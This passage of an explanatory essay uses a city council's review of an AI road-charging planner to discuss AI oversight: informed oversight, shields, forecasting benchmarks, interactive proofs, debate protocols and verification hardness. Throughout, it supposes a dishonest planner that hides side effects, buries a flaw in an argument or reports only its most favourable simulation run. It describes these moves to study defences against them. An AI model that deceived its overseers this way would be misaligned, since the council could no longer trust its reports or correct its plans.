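They propose *informed oversight* to guard against misalignment. The overseer tries to learn everything the AI system "knew" when it produced its output, including biases the system couldn't put into words. An overseer that learns all of this and always judges it correctly can rule out misalignment. For the road charges, the council would ask for the main side effects and have some way to detect whether the planner was hiding one.

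They note that informed oversight doesn't cover side effects that the AI system didn't know about. Their example is an AI that designs a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, like ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. The harm comes from the chemistry rather than the AI system, so looking inside the system wouldn't reveal it. Similarly, a council that could read the planner's every thought would learn nothing about the cleaners if the planner had never considered them.

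To guard against mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend making systems more capable, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, deploying it in stages, and using *shields*, programs that check each action before the system carries it out. They mention an AI system for cooling data centres that used a shield to stay within safe operating limits. The council could use a shield to reject any charge above 6 dollars or any charge on the road to the emergency department. However, a trial in one district can reveal harms that nobody has thought of, which a shield would not block.

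They consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and leave it out of the rest of their paper. They argue that ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. But they use "severe harm" to mean an incident that significantly harms humanity. Adding an hour of travel for ten thousand residents is far less serious than that, as are nearly all the mistakes a council worries about. Their exceptions include AI research that produces a dangerous technology without anyone recognising the danger, which is close to the ice-nine case.

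Sometimes the reviewer knows something the planner doesn't, and on that point the fourth premise is false. Shah and colleagues point out that medical staff often pass on key information by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital records may lack it and make a poor decision. Similarly, a councillor whose sister cleans the hospital may know that the night shift always overruns by twenty minutes, which no timetable shows.

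### How well AI systems forecast

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI systems predict events better than people. The systems they test are usually language models inside a program that guides them through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular contests between such bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest for early 2026. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on 198 questions, combined their forecasts, and compared the combined forecasts with the professionals' on 99 other questions, such as whether a certain company would file to go public by March. The professionals had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

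If the event in a yes-or-no question happens, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each average score into probabilities, for a question where the professionals gave a 60% chance to what happened.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
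|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals' lead was not statistically significant in either 2026 contest. That doesn't prove the teams are equal, but the spring results limit how far ahead the bots could be. At the end of the 95% range most favourable to the bots, they would have given 61.4% where the professionals gave 60%. Individual bots did worse than the bot team. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

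ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that, by the institute's own account, grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim on those grounds. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

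*AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, cautions against trusting claims of parity between AI and human forecasters that rest on past events, because the AI may benefit from hindsight. Contests on future questions avoid this problem. According to the Hindustan Times, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, with other AIs second and fifth and people third and fourth. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, writes that he now thinks they are close to human performance, though he didn't think so a year earlier.

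The near-tie has two possible explanations. The best people and the best AI systems may both be close to the limit of what anyone can predict from public information. Or the AI systems may be on their way past the human level, and the contests happened to take place as they reached it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) offers some evidence for a limit. On questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, ForecastBench shows each forecaster the market price. Of 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, none demonstrably beat that price, and the two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters. As possible evidence against a limit, the Hindustan Times reports that a developer of AI forecasters turned 35 dollars into 1.94 million in seven months on one such market. That could be skill, but it could also be luck, since newspapers seldom write about people who lose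 such bets.

The council's question is harder than any of these. The Metaculus questions had answers within months, and according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the ForecastBench questions resolved by then were mostly short-range too. The questions quoted here are about what will happen, whereas the council wants to know what would happen over ten years if it adopted a plan that no city has tried. Tying with professionals on whether a company will go public by March is weak evidence of an ability to predict the plan's effects.

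The results give some support to the fourth premise if the reviewer is an ordinary council. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. A planner at that level could forecast about five times further ahead than most councillors, at least on questions of that kind. But a council with the money could hire ten professional forecasters and, judging by the 2026 results, forecast about as well as the planner. It could also test the planner locally before the trial in one district, by asking the planner and the professionals for the probabilities of a hundred events there, such as whether the 2:15 night bus will leave anyone behind in the first week.

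## Checking a claimed outcome without repeating the simulation

Suppose the planner reports that it simulated ten years of traffic and that journeys became six minutes shorter. The council may want to know whether the simulation really gave that result, but repeating it on a slower computer could take years. Comparing the planner with professional forecasters would test its general record, but not the claim the council is voting on.

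Some results, such as the school bus timetable, can be checked by examining them, but the figure of six minutes can't, because a true figure and an invented one look the same. Computer scientists have found ways to attach evidence to results like this figure, so that a small computer can check a calculation that only a large one could perform.

### Verifiable delay functions

Solving a time-lock puzzle means squaring a number over and over, and only someone who knows the secret primes can check the answer quickly. In 2018, Dan Boneh, Joseph Bonneau, Benedikt Bünz and Ben Fisch defined a *verifiable delay function*, a calculation that takes a set time however many computers share the work, but whose result anyone can check quickly without knowing a secret.

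The same year, Benjamin Wesolowski found a very short proof that the claimed result of a chain of squarings is correct. The small puzzle, in which dividing 2^1024 by 77 leaves a remainder of 16, shows how the proof works.

1. The planner announces the answer, 16.
2. Only then does the checker pick a random prime number, say 3.
3. The planner divides the exponent by 3, which gives 1024 = 3 × 341 + 1, and sends the remainder of 2^341, which is 46.
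4. The checker works out 46 × 46 × 46 × 2 = 194,672 and divides by 77. The remainder is 16, as claimed.

The check works because 2^341 cubed, times 2, is 2^1024. To defend a wrong answer such as 17, the planner would need a number whose cube, times 2, leaves a remainder of 17. Trial and error might find one when the numbers are this small. With a 600-digit divisor and a random prime of about 40 digits in place of 3, nobody knows how to find one without the divisor's factors. Rivest's puzzle number would be unsuitable because he knows its factors and could fake a proof.

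The checker needs a few hundred multiplications to verify a chain of 80 trillion squarings. The exponent is too long to write down, but the checker can find its remainder after division by the random prime in about 50 small steps.

This proof depends on the algebra of squaring, so it doesn't carry over to a traffic simulation. Cryptographers have other short proofs that can show an ordinary program produced a given output, and these are already in wide use (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026, *How to Avoid Debate*). Producing one usually takes far more computing than running the program, which limits how large a simulation the planner could handle this way.

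### Interactive proofs

In an *interactive proof*, a weak checker questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The checker should accept a true claim and reject a false one with high probability. In 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a method for doing this with a few random questions.

Take the formula 3x + 2xy + y, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 3, 1 and 6, which add up to 10. Suppose the planner claims they add up to 12.

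- The checker asks for the total as a formula in x alone, with the two values of y already added together. The true formula is 8x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. To support its claim, the planner has to send something else, such as 8x + 2, whose values add up to 12.
- The checker picks a random number for x, say 5. The planner's formula gives 42 there, so the planner must now defend 42 as the total for x = 5. The true total is 41.
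- The checker asks for the formula in y when x is 5. The true one is 11y + 15. The planner needs values that add up to 42, so it sends 12y + 15.
- The checker picks a random y, say 7. The planner's formula gives 99. Putting x = 5 and y = 7 into the original formula gives 92, and the lie is exposed.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false claim goes undetected in a round only if the checker happens to pick the crossing point. With a million numbers to choose from, the chance of that is at most one in a million. If the formula had twenty such variables, the sum would have 1,048,576 terms, but the checker would need only twenty rounds and one evaluation of the formula.

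Adi Shamir soon extended the idea to every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes an extremely long time. Later versions also keep the prover's work manageable.

These proofs have a limitation that matters for a council. The checker set x to 5, although x was meant to be only 0 or 1. A formula has a value at 5, but "is this side street too busy?" can only be answered yes or no. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs become false when a calculation can consult a black box that gives answers but can't be inspected. They treat human judgement as such a black box.

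### Debate between two AI systems

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes until the argument narrows to a point small enough for the judge to settle. They proved that a judge with little computing power could decide the same large class of problems as in Shamir's theorem, even if the judge is a black box, but the proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. The proposal also relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

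In a debate about a calculation, one debater writes down every step, the other points to a single wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a circuit with 1,048,576 logic gates, the judge has to read at most 23 bits.

Rule 30 is a good test because nobody knows a shortcut for it. Suppose the planner writes out the first million rows, about a trillion cells, and reports that the last centre cell is black, while a rival system reports that it is white. The starting row is known, so if the planner is wrong, at least one cell in its record doesn't follow from the three cells above it. The rival identifies that cell. The council then reads an address of 40 binary digits and the colours of four cells, and checks the colours against the rule. So even if rule 30 is irreducible, a person can check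 its result in a minute, provided that a rival has also run it and reports the mistake.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give a similar guarantee for calculations that include human judgements. The honest debater needs little more computing than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge makes a fixed number of judgements, however long the calculation. With a contract, for example, a person would read a few sentences instead of the whole document. The three researchers also have in mind cases where an AI system proposes a plan and argues at length that it will have the desired effect. The main limitation is that the debaters must write out the entire argument, in steps that careful people could judge.

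#### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Debaters could save work by expanding only the part of an argument that they disagree about. This creates a problem that Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose the planner claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. A quick test shows that the claim is false but doesn't find a factor. The planner splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of the ten claims must be false, but neither debater can tell which, so the rival doesn't know which one to challenge.

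*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rival's task. The rival gives a probability for each of the ten claims, and the planner must choose one claim and say whether the rival's estimate is too high or too low. If the rival gives each claim a 10% chance of being false, a planner that can't find the flaw will probably pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. The planner therefore gets little reward, and splitting that claim again makes the error even smaller.

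An honest planner can provably win if it can answer all the claims in its argument and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't overturn the conclusion. An honest rival can hold its own against a dishonest planner even when the argument is unstable, but only on average over many questions, not on each one. The rival's work also grows steeply with the number of claims at each stage, so each stage can have only a few. An early version of the main theorem's proof had an error, which three of the researchers later found and corrected.

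*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol with a guarantee for each individual question. The rival can reject an argument as too sensitive to single mistakes. Otherwise it picks one supporting claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that claim.

Suppose a conclusion rests on 99 claims, each of those rests on 99 more, and each of those rests on another 99. The bottom level then has 970,299 claims. The number of random checks needed to expose a lie depends on how the claims support the conclusion.

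| How the argument works at each level | Smallest share of the "true" claims that must be false if the conclusion is false | Average number of checks to find a lie three levels down |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 99 must be true, and the planner says 66 are | 17 in 66 | 59 |
| Most of the 99 must be true, and the planner says 50 are | 1 in 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 1 in 99 | 970,299 |

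Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on the same argument.

The last row matters most for the road charges. "Journeys become shorter on most roads" can be true despite several mistakes, so spot checks work well. But "No night bus will leave anyone behind" is false if even one bus leaves someone behind, and spot checks would probably miss the cleaners' bus unless the rival already suspected it.

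Debate also needs a rival that is as capable as the planner and willing to expose it. Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt that this is realistic, since two AI systems may have different abilities or both be dishonest. They show that a single prover is enough when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the black box's answers were wrong. If any 1% of the answers could be wrong without changing the result, the checker needs on the order of 100 of them, however many the full calculation used. They cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this can't work for every calculation, because some results depend on every answer being right.

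### The model and the judge

These methods check that a stated calculation gives a stated result, but not that the calculation describes the city. A proof that the Imperial College program had run correctly in March 2020 would not have corrected its reproduction number. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes the same objection to Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal that combines a model of the world, a safety requirement and a program that checks one against the other. Its guarantees are only as good as the model and the requirement.

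A proof about one simulation also doesn't show what happened in the others. The planner could run 1,000 versions of the city with different assumptions and prove the result of the most favourable one. The council could make this harder by requiring the planner to fix its model and data in advance and then choosing the run's random numbers itself, but it would still have to judge the assumptions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of research on this kind of oversight. That would suit the council, because its main uncertainty is how drivers will behave, which it can learn only from evidence about drivers.

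Debate also relies on a judge who gets the small steps right. If an argument has 4,000 steps and the councillors would misjudge 1% of them, they would rule wrongly on 40, and a dishonest rival needs only one. Asking more people helps if their errors are independent. For example, if each councillor is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. But a majority vote doesn't correct a misconception about bus passengers that all five share.

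Some small steps may also be impossible for any judge to check by reasoning alone. "Half the drivers on this road would accept a ten-minute detour" is short and precise, but a councillor can't tell by thinking about it whether it is true. The debate can end there, with both sides' arguments reduced to a question that only a survey or a trial of the detour could answer.

### Claims that verification is intractable

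Some researchers argue that checking AI systems is hopeless in principle. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims to prove that deciding whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. For a problem in the class coNP, a "no" answer always has short evidence that can be checked quickly, but a "yes" answer may not. Here the evidence for a "no" is one input on which the system behaves unsafely. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves all of them, though nobody has proved it.

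Yao's proof uses a logical formula with m yes-or-no inputs to define a system that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input. Anyone who could quickly check whether such systems are perfectly safe could also quickly check whether any given formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

The proof covers perfect safety and error rates below 1 in 2^m, which is about one in a million for 20 inputs. Larger error rates are easier to test. If a system passes 300 tests on randomly chosen inputs, the council can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of all inputs. Being equally confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion tests, and Yao argues that powerful systems will need to be that reliable.

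Großmann also reports that checking even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, a similar level of difficulty. Checking one type of transformer, the design behind language models, is far harder, and for programs in general no method can always give an answer. But Großmann adds that these are worst-case results, so restricted systems aren't necessarily hard to check.

A worst-case result means that any fast method must fail on some cases, but it doesn't show that the council's case is one of them. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes this point about hardness results in general. A particular case may have a regularity that someone can exploit. For example, engineers regularly use software to solve very large logic problems from chip design, although problems of that type are NP-complete.

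Yao replies that worst cases are the right concern for advanced AI, because a powerful system with the wrong goals would seek out situations where the checks on it fail. That is a good reason not to rely on luck, since a dishonest planner could design a plan that is hard to check, much as it could hide a flaw behind a 600-digit number. But the theorem is about a checker who has to give the right verdict on every system. Yao's conclusion that safety through machine learning is impossible doesn't follow from it, and neither does the conclusion that a council must accept plans it can't check.

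### Plans in a form people can check

Suppose the council wants to be sure that no car trip will cost more than 10 dollars. If the plan prices each of 4,000 stretches of road separately, the council has to find the most expensive route that doesn't pass the same junction twice. For road networks in general, checking whether every such route stays below a limit is coNP-complete, the same difficulty as in Yao's proof. Good software might still manage it for this city. If the plan instead caps each driver's charges at 10 dollars a day, much as Stockholm did, the council can confirm the limit by reading one line of the plan.

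The council can therefore ask the planner to propose only plans that come with a way to check the claimed outcome, and reject the rest. Yao lists a similar restriction, limiting AI systems to what people can verify, as one of three ways forward. The council would then reject some good plans. Similarly, prover-estimator debate can reject a correct argument that depends too delicately on its parts.

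A cap limits what drivers pay, but it doesn't ensure that the cleaners can board their bus. Instead of relying on a forecast, the council could contractually require the bus company to send a second bus within fifteen minutes whenever the night bus leaves someone behind. The council can read that clause before the vote and check every night whether the company complies, without knowing how many people will switch from cars to buses. The council would have to pay for a driver on standby, including on the many nights when the first bus has room for everyone.
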